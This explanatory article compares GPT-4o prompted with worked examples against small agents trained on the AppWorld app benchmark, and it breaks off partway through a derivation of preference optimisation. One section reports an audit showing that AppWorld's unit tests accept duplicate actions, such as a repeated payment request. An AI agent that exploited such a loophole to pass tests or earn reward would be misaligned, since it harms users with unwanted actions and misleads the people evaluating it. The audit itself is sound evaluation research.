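# Prompted large models and small trained agents: how in-context demonstrations compare with fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning

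## What are a prompted agent and a trained agent?

In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in 2024, on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. GPT-4o scored close to the best small trained agents when its prompt included well-chosen examples of solved tasks. Unlike those agents, it had not been trained on the benchmark.

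An agent, in this literature, is a language model that acts in a software environment one step at a time and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. For example, an agent can split a dinner bill by logging in to a payment app and requesting the money, rather than just explaining how to do it as a chatbot would. Developers can make a model better at such tasks by putting worked examples in its prompt, the text it receives before it acts. They can also train it, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to turn that text into an output. Gupta and colleagues prompted GPT-4o with examples and studied which ones to show and where to put them. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model by several methods. The prompted GPT-4o came close to the performance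 of the resulting agents.

### The loop that both kinds of agent run

Both papers use the ReAct loop, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023. At every step the model writes a thought, which is a sentence or two of reasoning about its progress, and an action. The environment executes the action and returns an observation, such as a list of search results or an error message. The model then receives the original prompt and everything that has happened so far, and writes the next thought and action.

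Take a task that Gupta and colleagues print in their prompts. Joyce Weaver, a fictional user, wants to request 13 dollars from a friend, Stacy, on the payment app Venmo, with a note about yesterday's meal and with the request visible to the public. The prompt supplies Joyce's name, email address and phone number, plus a handful of rules. It supplies neither the Venmo password nor Stacy's Venmo identity, nor even a list of what Venmo can do, so the agent has to find all of these by acting. A successful run could go like this:

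1. The agent reasons that it needs to know Venmo's functions and prints the list from a documentation app. The observation is a long list of names with one-line descriptions.
2. It opens the specification of the login function, which takes an email address and a password.
3. It fetches Joyce's passwords from an app called Supervisor, which holds the user's own details, and logs in. Venmo returns an access token, a string of characters that later Venmo calls have to include.
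4. It searches Venmo for Stacy. If several people match, the contact book in the phone app can settle which of them is the friend.
5. It reads the specification for payment requests and creates one with Stacy's identity, the amount, the note and the public setting.
6. It calls a function named `complete_task`, and the run ends.

The order follows Gupta and colleagues' plan for this task, and the lookups are like those in Chen and colleagues' transcripts.

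In symbols, let $c$ be the fixed part of the prompt (the setup, the rules, any examples and the task itself), and let $h_t = \langle r_1, a_1, o_1, \dots, r_t, a_t, o_t \rangle$ be the thoughts, actions and observations up to step $t$. The model draws its next thought and action from a probability distribution that depends on both:

$$r_{t+1}, a_{t+1} \sim P_{LM}(\cdot \mid c, h_t)$$

The environment supplies $o_{t+1}$, and the loop repeats until the agent declares the task complete or runs out of steps (the limit is 50 in both papers' evaluations). A trajectory is the full record of an attempt. Researchers call it a rollout when they sample it from a model, usually to train that model.

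Real runs are less direct than Joyce's. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) includes a failed attempt to send 234 dollars to someone called Jack. The agent didn't receive its access token until turn 22, counting the agent's and the environment's turns separately. The environment also signals a mistaken assumption only if it causes an error. In one of Chen and colleagues' transcripts, the task is to like all of today's Venmo transactions that involve the user's roommates. Early in training, the agent treated the user's Venmo friends as the roommates, liked two transactions and declared the task complete. The environment reported that execution had succeeded, which meant only that the code had run. Late in training, the agent looked up the roommates in the phone's contact book and liked four transactions.

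### Changing the prompt and changing the weights

In-context learning is a language model's ability to handle an unfamiliar task after seeing a few solved examples in its prompt, with no training on that task. For a task like translation, each example pairs an input $x$ with an output $y$. The model receives $\langle x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x_{\text{test}} \rangle$ and continues the text with an output for $x_{\text{test}}$. An agent's task has no single output, so its example, or demonstration, is usually an entire trajectory from another task, placed in the prompt before the current task. A developer can use the same demonstration for every task or retrieve ones that suit each task.

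A demonstration changes only the text on which the model conditions its next step, not the model's weights, so its effect is gone if the developer deletes it. Much of what it conveys is how the apps work. Gupta and colleagues tell the model that the email addresses and access tokens in an example are no longer valid, but that the apps' functions are the same, so it need not look up a specification that an example already contains. For Joyce's request, a solved Venmo task would presumably save the agent several lookups, more than a solved task about counting Spotify playlists would.

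Training works on the model itself. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, the model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability $p_\theta$, and training adjusts $\theta$ so that better continuations become likelier. In reinforcement learning, "better" has a numerical meaning. The agent attempts a task, a program scores the attempt with a reward $R$, and training moves $\theta$ towards a higher average reward over the trajectories $x$ that the agent produces:

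$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho_\theta}\,[R(x)]$$

Here $\rho_\theta$ is the distribution of trajectories that a model with weights $\theta$ produces when it acts in the environment. Other methods train the model to imitate successful trajectories or to learn from pairs of better and worse ones.

Chen and colleagues started all their trained agents from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which the Chinese company Alibaba offers for download. They trained it with LoRA, a technique that freezes the 32 billion original weights and learns small additional matrices. "Changing the weights" therefore means adding a learned correction to the original weights. Training does not change the apps, the documentation or the loop.

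A trained agent doesn't need room in its prompt for what it has learned, but it needs more training to gain new knowledge. Gupta and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer demonstrations, arguing that training is too expensive for larger, more powerful models and for keeping an agent up to date with new tasks. However, the model has to process demonstrations again at every step.

A prompted agent is one whose weights have not been trained on the target environment, though GPT-4o had already been through a great deal of other training before it was given an AppWorld task. A trained agent still has a prompt, and Chen and colleagues put one worked example of a successful run in the prompt of every agent they evaluated. (They still call their untrained baselines "zero-shot", a term Gupta and colleagues reserve for prompts without a demonstration trajectory.) Both groups also used AppWorld's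 practice tasks. Gupta and colleagues turned them into demonstrations, while Chen and colleagues trained on some and used others to choose the best version of each agent. The two approaches therefore differ in whether the practice material ends up in the prompt or in the weights.

### The apps and the tests

AppWorld, published by Harsh Trivedi and colleagues in 2024, simulates nine apps: Gmail, Venmo, Amazon, Spotify, the expense-sharing app Splitwise, the note-taking app SimpleNote, the to-do list Todoist, a phone and a file system. Agents operate them through 457 APIs, functions that a program calls where a person would tap on a screen. The apps contain the digital activity of about 100 fictional people, according to *AppWorld Normal*, a leaderboard page at Princeton University. Chen and colleagues say the apps store up to 30 million tokens of data, far more than an agent could read in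 one run, so it has to search.

The agent's actions are pieces of Python code. A Python interpreter runs them and keeps their variables from one step to the next, so an access token saved at step 3 is still there at step 5. Code can also loop over a list, so a single action may call an API dozens of times, and tasks therefore involve many more API calls than steps. *TabAgent* (2026) reports that tasks in the normal test set average 42.5 calls, 8.2 different APIs and 1.5 apps, with a maximum of 244 calls. In the harder test set, the averages are 46.8 calls, 10.5 APIs and 2.0 apps, and the maximum is 649 calls.

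Each task comes with unit tests, short programs that inspect the apps' databases after the run. They check that the agent made the requested changes and no others. If the task calls for an answer, they also compare it with the correct one. The agent may reach the right final state in any way, but the task counts as solved only if every test passes. One of Chen and colleagues' agents had to download the liked songs in a user's Spotify library. It downloaded all the songs the user had liked, including some outside the library. It passed four of the six tests, so it failed the task.

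The check for unwanted changes has gaps. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) planted mistakes in correct solutions to 48 AppWorld tasks from 16 templates. The tests rejected all 168 runs with missing work or wrong values, but they accepted a duplicate action in every task from two of the templates. An agent could send a coworker the same payment request twice, or add a song to a queue twice, and still pass. None of the 16 templates belongs to a test set, so the audit gives no direct evidence that published scores are too high. Abrich also looked through AppWorld's original baseline runs, which do come from the test sets, and found 29 that repeated a payment request call, but all 29 had failed anyway. This loophole seems unlikely to distort comparisons between agents much, although the payment template is in the training set, where an agent that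 sent a duplicate request would still get full reward.

### The splits and the scores

AppWorld's tasks come in groups of three. A scenario is a template with blanks, and each of its three variants fills the blanks differently. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, a later extension of the benchmark, give the example of buying a shirt on Amazon, where the colour and the size vary. The scenarios fall into four splits:

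| Split | Scenarios | Tasks | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 30 | 90 | training, or making demonstrations |
| Dev | 19 | 57 | choosing settings and versions |
| Test-N (normal) | 56 | 168 | testing on familiar apps |
| Test-C (challenge) | 139 | 417 | testing on harder tasks with unfamiliar apps |

Each of the 417 challenge tasks requires at least one tool from an app that the agent did not see in training, while the agent can complete the 168 normal tasks with tools it has already seen (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *ToolCompass*).

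The original AppWorld paper lists 105 training tasks and 60 dev tasks, but the public release contains only 90 and 57, as *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) also notes. The usable total is 732 tasks, although Gupta and colleagues report 722. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) leaves out two more dev tasks because their definitions contain bugs.

AppWorld has two standard scores. Task goal completion (TGC) is the percentage of tasks that an agent solves. Scenario goal completion (SGC) is the percentage of scenarios in which it solves all three variants. Gupta and colleagues add reliable TGC, the percentage of tasks that the agent solves in repeated runs, in order to separate dependable success from luck. Suppose that an invented scenario consists of three payment requests and that an agent attempts each of them twice:

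| Variant | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request 13 dollars from Stacy | solved | solved |
| Request 20 dollars from Omar | solved | failed |
| Request 8 dollars from Lena | failed | solved |

TGC is 67% in both runs, since the agent solves two of the three tasks each time. SGC is zero in both, because the agent never solves all three in the same run. Reliable TGC is 33%, because only the request to Stacy succeeds in both runs.

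SGC can never exceed TGC, and the gap between them depends on how an agent's failures are spread across scenarios. An agent that solves 60% of tasks would complete about 22% of scenarios ($0.6^3 = 0.216$) if its successes were independent, but 60% if it always solved either all three variants or none. Two agents with the same TGC can therefore have very different SGCs, and the one with the higher SGC copes better when only the details of a request change. SGC is also the coarser measure. Test-N has 56 scenarios, so one scenario changes SGC by 1.8 percentage points, while one task changes TGC by 0.6.

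## How are demonstrations made, chosen and placed in the prompt?

AppWorld's practice tasks come with tests but no records of an agent solving them, so Gupta and colleagues had to make their own demonstrations to choose from. They had GPT-4o attempt the tasks and kept the attempts that passed the tests.

### Building a pool of solved tasks

Their procedure, iterative annotation, goes through the unsolved tasks in rounds. For each task:

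1. A search picks the already solved task whose wording is most similar. At the very start there is none, so the agent works without an example.
2. GPT-4o attempts the current task with the solved task's trajectory in its prompt.
3. AppWorld's unit tests check the outcome. If they all pass, the new trajectory joins the pool at once, and the next task can already use it. If any test fails, the task waits for the next round, when the pool will be larger.

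GPT-4o ran at a temperature of 0.1, at which a model's output varies little. Retrying with the same prompt would probably have repeated many of the same mistakes, whereas a new example changes the prompt.

With this procedure, GPT-4o solved 141 of the 147 train and dev tasks, including at least one from 48 of the 49 scenarios. Each scenario has three variants that differ only in details, so the first one solved presumably served as a close example for the other two.

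Like reinforcement learning, this method needs a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded. The tests check the final state of the apps, so a trajectory can enter the pool even if it includes detours and failed calls. Gupta and colleagues note that in practice the solutions could also come from an existing system.

Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, had used a similar idea a month earlier. Their agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and retrieved examples from a database at every step. With a fixed database, it solved 73% of the test tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. When the agent could add its own successful trajectories from training tasks to the database, it solved 89%. The larger GPT-4o solved 88% with the fixed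 database, so improving the collection of examples helped about as much as switching to the larger model.

Two refinements brought the smaller model to 93%. One builds several databases in parallel and replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. The other rates each trajectory by how well the agent did on the tasks it was retrieved for, and keeps the best-rated ones. ALFWorld's usual test has 134 tasks, so the last four points come to five or six tasks. Still, rating trajectories this way addresses a weakness of checking only for success, since a run can reach its goal by luck and make a poor example. Gupta and colleagues don't use such a filter, and keep the first trajectory that passes the tests in the pool.

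### Choosing examples singly or as a set

For each test task, Gupta and colleagues use the task's wording to search the pool, then place one or two whole trajectories in the prompt. They compare three ways of choosing the trajectories.

Cosine similarity is the simplest. An encoder, a small language model that turns text into numbers, represents each task description as a single vector of length one. The score of a candidate $z$ for the new task $x$ is the product of their vectors:

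$$\text{cosine}(x, z) = \mathbf{r}_x^{\top}\mathbf{r}_z$$

A single vector has to summarise the entire description, so it can lose details. BERTScore-Recall (BSR) keeps one vector for each token, computed in the context of its sentence. For every token $x_i$ of the new task, it looks for the most similar token $z_j$ in the candidate, then takes a weighted average of these best matches:

$$\text{BSR}(x, z) = \sum_{i} w(x_i)\,\max_{j}\,\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\mathbf{z}_j$$

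The weights $w(x_i)$ add up to one and are usually equal. "Recall" means that the score measures how much of the new task the candidate covers. Any other content in the candidate does not lower the score.

Gupta, Gardner and Singh (2023) introduced BSR for choosing examples in *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, but noted that, like cosine similarity, it scores candidates one at a time, so the two best may be near-copies of each other. In their illustration, a user wants to add a meeting with Jim and his manager for tomorrow. The two most similar examples in the pool both request a meeting with Jim alone. Neither contains the command that finds someone's manager, and the model leaves that command out. A request about Doug and his boss is less similar overall but contains the missing command.

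Their remedy, Set-BSR, scores a set of examples $Z$ as a whole. Each token of the new task counts with the best match that any example in the set provides:

$$\text{Set-BSR}(x, Z) = \sum_{i} w(x_i)\,\max_{z \in Z}\,\max_{j}\,\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\mathbf{z}_j$$

Suppose that an AppWorld task is to request 20 dollars on Venmo from each of the user's roommates. The agent must find out who the roommates are, which means looking in the phone's contact book. The table gives invented match scores for three words of the task and three solved tasks:

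| Solved task | "request" | "Venmo" | "roommates" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Request 13 dollars from Stacy on Venmo | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| B: Request 8 dollars from Lena on Venmo | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| C: Text my roommates that the rent is due | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.47 |

Ranking by BSR selects A and B. Together they still score 0.70, because B covers nothing that A does not, and the prompt contains no example of looking up roommates. The pair A and C scores 0.90 because C's trajectory contains the contact-book lookup, even though C is the least similar of the three tasks.

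Searching a large pool for the best set could take a long time, so Gupta, Gardner and Singh build the set greedily. They start with the best single example, then repeatedly add whichever one raises the set's score most. If no candidate raises the score, they start covering the task afresh. The score is submodular, meaning that an example never adds more to a set than it would to part of that set. This guarantees that the greedy choice comes within a constant factor of the best possible score. Gupta and colleagues' search is small, since filling two places in the prompt from 141 trajectories gives only 9,870 possible pairs.

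In the 2023 experiments, selecting examples jointly helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On tasks that translate a sentence into a formal command, OpenAI's Codex model, given eight examples, averaged 53.4% with cosine similarity, 61.2% with BSR and 70.3% with Set-BSR. The gap was widest on a set of calendar requests that combined familiar parts in new ways, where the three scores were 11.9%, 31.5% and 61.2%. But Set-BSR did slightly worse than BSR on school mathematics problems (67.4% against 68.1%). It also lowered a much smaller model's score from 90.9% to 61.5% on judging whether a film review is positive, a task with no parts to cover. Because Set-BSR selects examples to cover every word, it can pick ones that have little to do with the task.

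Joint selection seems like it should help on AppWorld, where tasks combine logins, lookups and payments in different ways. But all three methods can use only the information in the task description. For a request to pay Stacy, this doesn't include the agent's need for a password from the Supervisor app, or the possibility that a search will return several pages of results. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which arises because the candidates have solutions that show the necessary steps and the new task does not.

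### How much did the choice of examples matter?

The chosen trajectories stay in the prompt, before the task, for the whole run. They appear as a conversation between the agent and the environment, in the format the agent has to use.

Gupta and colleagues ran GPT-4o on Test-N with nine selections of demonstrations. The fixed demonstration is a simplified trajectory that AppWorld's creators wrote by hand. All the others come from the pool of GPT-4o's own solutions.

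| Examples in the prompt | TGC | Reliable TGC | SGC | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 22.0 | 15.2 | 21.9 |
| One, fixed | 50.6 | 40.5 | 30.4 | 14.6 |
| One, random | 58.9 | 43.5 | 37.5 | 14.8 |
| One, by cosine | 64.0 | 57.1 | 44.6 | 13.4 |
| One, by BSR | 61.0 | 52.4 | 44.6 | 13.5 |
| Two, random | 58.9 | 45.8 | 33.9 | 13.8 |
| Two, by cosine | 63.7 | 57.1 | 44.6 | 12.6 |
| Two, by BSR | 64.9 | 59.5 | 50.0 | 12.2 |
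| Two, by Set-BSR | 65.8 | 61.3 | 53.6 | 11.5 |

TGC rises by 30.7 points from no example to the best pair. About half of that gain (15.5 points) comes from adding the same fixed example to every task. Replacing the fixed example with a random trajectory from the pool adds 8.3 points. Gupta and colleagues plausibly credit this to the use of the agent's own trajectories, but the random examples also vary from task to task, which could also explain the gain. Using one of GPT-4o's own trajectories as the fixed example would have separated the two explanations.

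Choosing the most similar task by cosine adds 5.1 points over a random choice, and moving from there to the Set-BSR pair adds only 1.8, or three tasks out of 168. (Gupta and colleagues' introduction puts the advantage of a single well-chosen example over the fixed one at 16 points. Their own table gives 13.4.)

Choosing relevant examples improved reliability more than the average score. With a random example, reliable TGC is 43.5, about three quarters of TGC, so many of the agent's successes did not repeat. Choosing by cosine similarity raises reliable TGC to 57.1, nearly nine tenths of TGC. With the Set-BSR pair, the agent repeatedly solves almost every task that it solves at all. SGC follows a similar pattern. The three variants of a scenario have nearly the same wording, so retrieval will often return the same examples for them, which may be why the agent more often solves all three.

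The evidence for choosing examples jointly is weaker. Adding a second example chosen at random or by cosine similarity did not improve TGC. BSR and Set-BSR pairs did better than single examples, and the Set-BSR pair beat the BSR pair on every measure, but only by 0.9 points of TGC and 3.6 points of SGC, or two scenarios out of 56. The Set-BSR pair's lead is consistent with the 2023 results, but a few lucky runs could explain a difference this small. The evidence for showing GPT-4o a relevant example is much stronger than the evidence for any particular way of finding one.

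Examples also shorten the runs. With the Set-BSR pair, the agent needed 11.5 steps on average, 47% fewer than with no example and 21% fewer than with the fixed example. This would be expected if the examples save it from looking up how the apps work.

### Showing less than a whole trajectory

Whole trajectories are long, and even a very similar one contains steps that are irrelevant to the current decision. Each extra trajectory adds on the order of 100,000 tokens to the total processed for a task. Gupta and colleagues tried smaller examples, built on either subtasks or single steps.

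The subtask version uses a plan-and-execute agent. A planner divides the task into subtasks, and an executor runs the ReAct loop on each. Joyce Weaver's payment request, for instance, becomes four subtasks, starting with logging in to Venmo. The planner's prompt contains four solved tasks with their plans, and the executor's contains trajectories of similar subtasks, which may come from different tasks. These trajectories are short, so more of them fit in the prompt.

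This agent solved 134 of the 147 practice tasks, which yielded 833 subtasks to use as examples. On Test-N it did worse than the ordinary ReAct agent, even with more examples in the executor's prompt. Gupta and colleagues think the likely reason is that the planner commits to a plan before any step is carried out. A ReAct agent that finds three people named Stacy can change course at the next step, while an executor has to work within a plan that doesn't account for the problem.

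One of Gupta and colleagues' printed examples illustrates the danger. For a task that involves commenting on payments from coworkers, the plan has the executor use its Venmo access token to get the list of coworkers from the phone app. That looks like a mistake, since a Venmo token should not open another app. The solution is in the pool, so the executor evidently completed the task, but it had to depart from the plan. Gupta and colleagues did not test their explanation with a planner that could revise its plan during the run. The handover between subtasks, where the executor gets only a summary of earlier work, could also have contributed.

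Snippets avoid the planning stage. They are pieces of one or two steps, cut from the same trajectories and shown for a single decision:

1. The agent writes a thought and an action as usual, and the environment returns an observation.
2. BSR compares the new thought with every thought in the pool. It keeps the two best matches at most, and drops any that score below 0.85.
3. Each match becomes a snippet, made up of the matching step (thought, action and observation) and the step that followed it, if there was one.
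4. The snippets go at the very end of the prompt, after the record of the current run. A short message explains that the agent reasoned similarly in an earlier task.
5. The model writes its next thought and action. The snippets then disappear, and the new thought starts a new search.

If $s_t$ stands for the snippets that thought $r_t$ retrieves, the model's next step follows

$$r_{t+1}, a_{t+1} \sim P_{LM}(\cdot \mid c, h_t, s_t)$$

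The first decision of a run has no snippets, because there is no thought yet to search with. By the time a snippet appears, the agent has already carried out the step it matches, so the following step is probably the useful part. For example, if the agent has just fetched the user's passwords to log in to Venmo, a snippet from another Venmo task would contain the same lookup and then the login call. Snippets are placed at the end of the prompt because language models tend to give more weight to recent text, and a trajectory at the beginning may be many thousands of tokens away by the time it becomes relevant.

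Gupta and colleagues report that snippets generally improved performance at very little cost, and they recommend using as many trajectories as possible and then adding a few snippets. But snippets did not improve their best configuration, the Set-BSR pair. Adding them left Test-N scores unchanged at 65.8 TGC and 53.6 SGC. On Test-C, whose tasks involve apps that none of the examples cover, TGC fell from 38.7 to 38.2 and SGC from 24.8 to 23.4. These losses, of about two tasks and two scenarios, are too small to show that snippets do harm, but the results give no reason to add snippets once two well-chosen trajectories are in the prompt. Perhaps the trajectories already contain most of the information in the snippets. There is better support for using snippets as a cheap substitute for a trajectory.

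### Choosing again at every step

Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Distillation*, tested that substitution on AppWorld. They collected trajectories from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 147 train and dev tasks and used them as examples for GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Before each decision, their search compares the current goal, plan and reasoning with those in the pool, averages the three cosine similarities, and returns windows of three to five steps. GPT-4.1-mini solved 55% of Test-N this way. With whole trajectories chosen once at the start, it solved 54% and cost more to run. On ALFWorld both versions solved 87%.

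Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DICE*, came to a different conclusion about choosing anew. DICE begins with a theory of why examples sometimes mislead. A demonstration mixes knowledge that transfers to the new task with details that belong only to the old one, such as a name or a location, and the model may pick up the wrong part. The ideal example $d$ would therefore minimise

$$J = I(d; TK_d) - \beta\, I(TK_d; A_t)$$

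where $TK_d$ is the transferable knowledge in the example, $A_t$ is the agent's next action, and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term penalises leftover detail from the old task. The second term, with weight $\beta$, rewards knowledge that helps to predict the next action.

Neither term is practical to compute, and the next action isn't known yet. Wang and colleagues therefore make several approximations. They ask a small language model, Google's gemma-2-2b-it, to write down the transferable knowledge in each demonstration. They treat the first term as the same for all demonstrations and drop it. In place of the unknown action, they have the same model extract the knowledge that the current situation calls for, $TK_t$. After a further approximation, the rule is to pick

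$$d^{\star} = \arg\max_{d}\; \text{sim}(TK_d, TK_t)$$

where sim is cosine similarity. So DICE in practice is a nearest-neighbour search, much like the others, except that it compares summaries of useful knowledge rather than task descriptions or thoughts. It repeats the search at every step and replaces the previous demonstrations. Wang and colleagues prove that their original criterion gives a tighter upper bound on the gap between performance on known and on new cases. That does not guarantee better performance, and the proof doesn't extend to the approximations, so the case for DICE rests on its experiments.

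Those experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo, a considerably older model. On ALFWorld, DICE raised the score of an ordinary ReAct agent from 57.5% to 67.9%, and that of Reflexion, an agent that criticises its own failed attempts and tries again, from 74.6% to 82.1%. When Wang and colleagues chose the examples only once, at the start of each task, the ReAct agent reached 61.2%. With examples chosen by a standard nearest-neighbour search on the task, it reached 58.2%. Most of the gain on ALFWorld thus came from choosing again at every step, as it did on a question-answering benchmark and in a simulated web shop.

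*Inference-Time Distillation*, however, found that choosing examples once worked as well on ALFWorld as choosing them at every step. This could be because its model, GPT-4.1-mini, is stronger than the other experiment's GPT-3.5-turbo and had six examples from a pool of 500 trajectories. With six whole trajectories in the prompt, the agent probably has most of the steps it will need from the start. Choosing at every step should matter more when the prompt has room for only a few examples or the model struggles to find the relevant part of a long prompt.

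### Examples from a stronger model

A model can use practice-task solutions that a different model produced. Gupta and colleagues gave GPT-4o's trajectories to GPT-4o-mini. Replacing the fixed demonstration with a Set-BSR pair and snippets raised GPT-4o-mini's TGC on Test-N by 14.3 points and reduced its steps by 40%. GPT-4o gained only slightly more from the same change, at 15.2 points.

The gain was larger in *Inference-Time Distillation*, partly because its baseline had no examples. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5's trajectories as examples raised GPT-4.1-mini from 28% to 55% on Test-N, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from 11% to 32%. Claude itself solved 83%, so the examples closed about half the gap for GPT-4.1-mini and less than a third for Llama. A pool of only five trajectories was enough to improve GPT-4.1-mini substantially. The number of examples per step mattered less. Accuracy rose from 49%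 with one example to 57% with five, but it varied between 52% and 57% from three to seven, with no consistent benefit beyond five.

Sarukkai and colleagues examined the 53 tasks that Claude had solved but GPT-4.1-mini had failed when given three examples. They used Gemini 3 Flash to identify the decisive step in each failure and judge whether the examples were related to it. It judged that they were in 48 cases. In 33 of these, the examples lacked something the task required, such as a particular API call or a way of handling an error. Contradictory examples accounted for only four of the 48 (8%).

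In one of the failures, GPT-4.1-mini had to remove songs from a Spotify queue. One of its three examples contained the call that reads the queue, but none contained a working way to delete from it. Claude had deleted the songs from back to front, which keeps the positions of the remaining songs correct. A user's request to remove songs doesn't mention the order of deletion, so searching for examples with similar wording might not find the right one even if the pool had it.

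The finding supports the reasoning behind Set-BSR, that the examples together should cover every step of the task. But it is weaker evidence than the count of 33 suggests, because a language model made the judgements and examined only failures. GPT-4.1-mini may also have lacked examples of some steps in many of the tasks it solved, in which case missing examples would not be enough to explain a failure.

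## How are the small agents trained?

Chen and colleagues compared nine ways of training a small agent on AppWorld's practice tasks. Three have the model imitate successful runs, two use pairs of better and worse attempts, and four are forms of reinforcement learning.

### What the methods share

Every method starts from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and trains it with LoRA. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, used LoRA on AppWorld with an 8-billion-parameter model, and gives the formula for a weight matrix after training:

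$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Training keeps the original matrix $W_0$ fixed and adjusts only $B$ and $A$, two long, thin matrices of width $r$. Chen and colleagues set $r$ to 16 and $\alpha$ to 32. For a square matrix with 5,120 rows, training then adjusts about 164,000 numbers instead of 26 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the agent initially behaves exactly like the base model.

The reinforcement learning methods train on 72 tasks from 24 of the 30 scenarios in the train split. Chen and colleagues left out the six hardest scenarios because including them hurt performance. In each iteration, they draw 40 tasks at random and sample six rollouts of each, 240 in total. The sampling temperature is 1.0, much higher than the 0.1 that Gupta and colleagues used to collect demonstrations, so the six attempts at a task usually differ. To avoid waiting for a few slow rollouts, they stop collecting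 once at least four rollouts of every task and 90% of all rollouts are complete.

A training rollout lasts up to 40 steps, and the agent can write up to 1,500 tokens at each step. The environment shortens API responses of more than 3,000 tokens and repeats the task after each observation. The trained agents' prompts also include a fixed demonstration.

The reward is the share of a task's unit tests that the rollout passes. The agent that downloaded too many Spotify songs passed four of six tests, which would earn a reward of 0.67 in training, even though the task counts as failed under TGC. Partial rewards let the reinforcement learning methods distinguish a rollout that fails a few tests from one that fails most or all of them.

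The methods differ in what they learn from:

| Method | What it learns from |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions (SFT-GT) | AppWorld's own solution programs, rewritten as 90 trajectories |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) | 1,613 successful rollouts, all collected in advance from the base model |
| Expert iteration (EI) | The current agent's successful rollouts |
| Direct preference optimisation with tree search (DPO-MCTS) | Stored pairs of better and worse steps from the same point in a task |
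| Direct multi-turn preference optimisation (DMPO) | Pairs of better and worse rollouts from the current agent |
| Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with a learned critic | Good and bad rollouts, compared with a predicted reward |
| REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) | Good and bad rollouts, compared with others of the same task |
| Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) | The same, with the differences rescaled for each task |
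| Leave-one-out PPO (LOOP) | The same as RLOO, but with several updates from each batch |

SFT-GT and RFT drew on all 90 tasks in the train split, so they had slightly more practice material than the reinforcement learning methods.

### Imitating successful runs

Supervised fine-tuning makes the steps of a given trajectory more probable. If $y_t$ is the thought and action at step $t$, and $h_{t-1}$ is everything that happened before it, training minimises

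$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid c, h_{t-1})\right]$$

over a dataset $D$ of trajectories. A step to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to this loss, and a step with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11. SFT-GT, RFT and expert iteration all minimise a loss of this kind, but they get their trajectories from different places.

SFT-GT uses the programs that AppWorld's creators wrote to prove that the tasks are solvable. Chen and colleagues split each program into steps of one top-level statement or loop, using the programmer's comments as the thought and the code as the action. They inserted the same observation after every step, stating that execution had succeeded.

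The result has the format of an agent's trajectory but lacks much of the content. Some programs rely on information that an agent could get only by acting. In one task, the agent has to read a text message and reply with the right list of film recommendations. The programmer already knew what the message said, so the solution has no step for finding out. The observations contain no results, so the model gets no practice in using one step's result to choose the next. Training on these trajectories made the model memorise solutions and perform worse than the base model on new tasks.

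RFT replaces the programs with the model's own successes. Chen and colleagues ran the base model on each of the 90 tasks at 20 temperatures, from 0.05 to 1.0. At each temperature they repeated the task until the model solved it or eight hours had passed. They collected 1,613 successful rollouts of a possible 1,800, covering 87 tasks, and trained the model to imitate them. In a second round, the trained model generated new rollouts. It solved one more task than the base model had, but training on these rollouts did not significantly improve performance.

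The three tasks that the base model never solved are variants of one scenario, and Chen and colleagues suspect that its instructions are incomplete. These tasks give RFT no training examples, because it keeps only complete successes. The scenario is also one of the 24 used for reinforcement learning, where a rollout that passes more tests than the others still provides a signal.

Expert iteration repeats the cycle of sampling and imitation in much smaller rounds. The agent attempts a batch of tasks, then learns to imitate the attempts that pass every test before starting the next batch. As the agent improves, it can solve tasks it previously failed, so the training data change too. Chen and colleagues used the same numbers of tasks and rollouts per round as in reinforcement learning.

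Expert iteration is close to reinforcement learning, with a weight of one for every complete success and zero for everything else. But a failed rollout never makes the agent less likely to repeat a mistake. For example, if the agent assumes in four of six attempts that Venmo friends are roommates, and fails each time, training discards those four attempts.

### Learning from pairs of attempts

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses failures by pairing a better output with a worse one. It starts from the goal of earning a high reward without moving far from a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before training. If $\beta$ sets how strongly to discourage such movement, the ideal model gives an output $y$ the probability

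$$p^*(y \mid h) = \frac{1}{Z(h)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid h)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The normaliser $Z(h)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Calculating it would require a sum over every possible output, which is impractical. DPO avoids the calculation by solving the equation for the reward:

$$R(y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid h)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid h)} + \beta \log Z(h)$$

It then assumes that the probability of preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both outputs follow the same history $h$, so $Z(h)$ cancels. Training can then minimise

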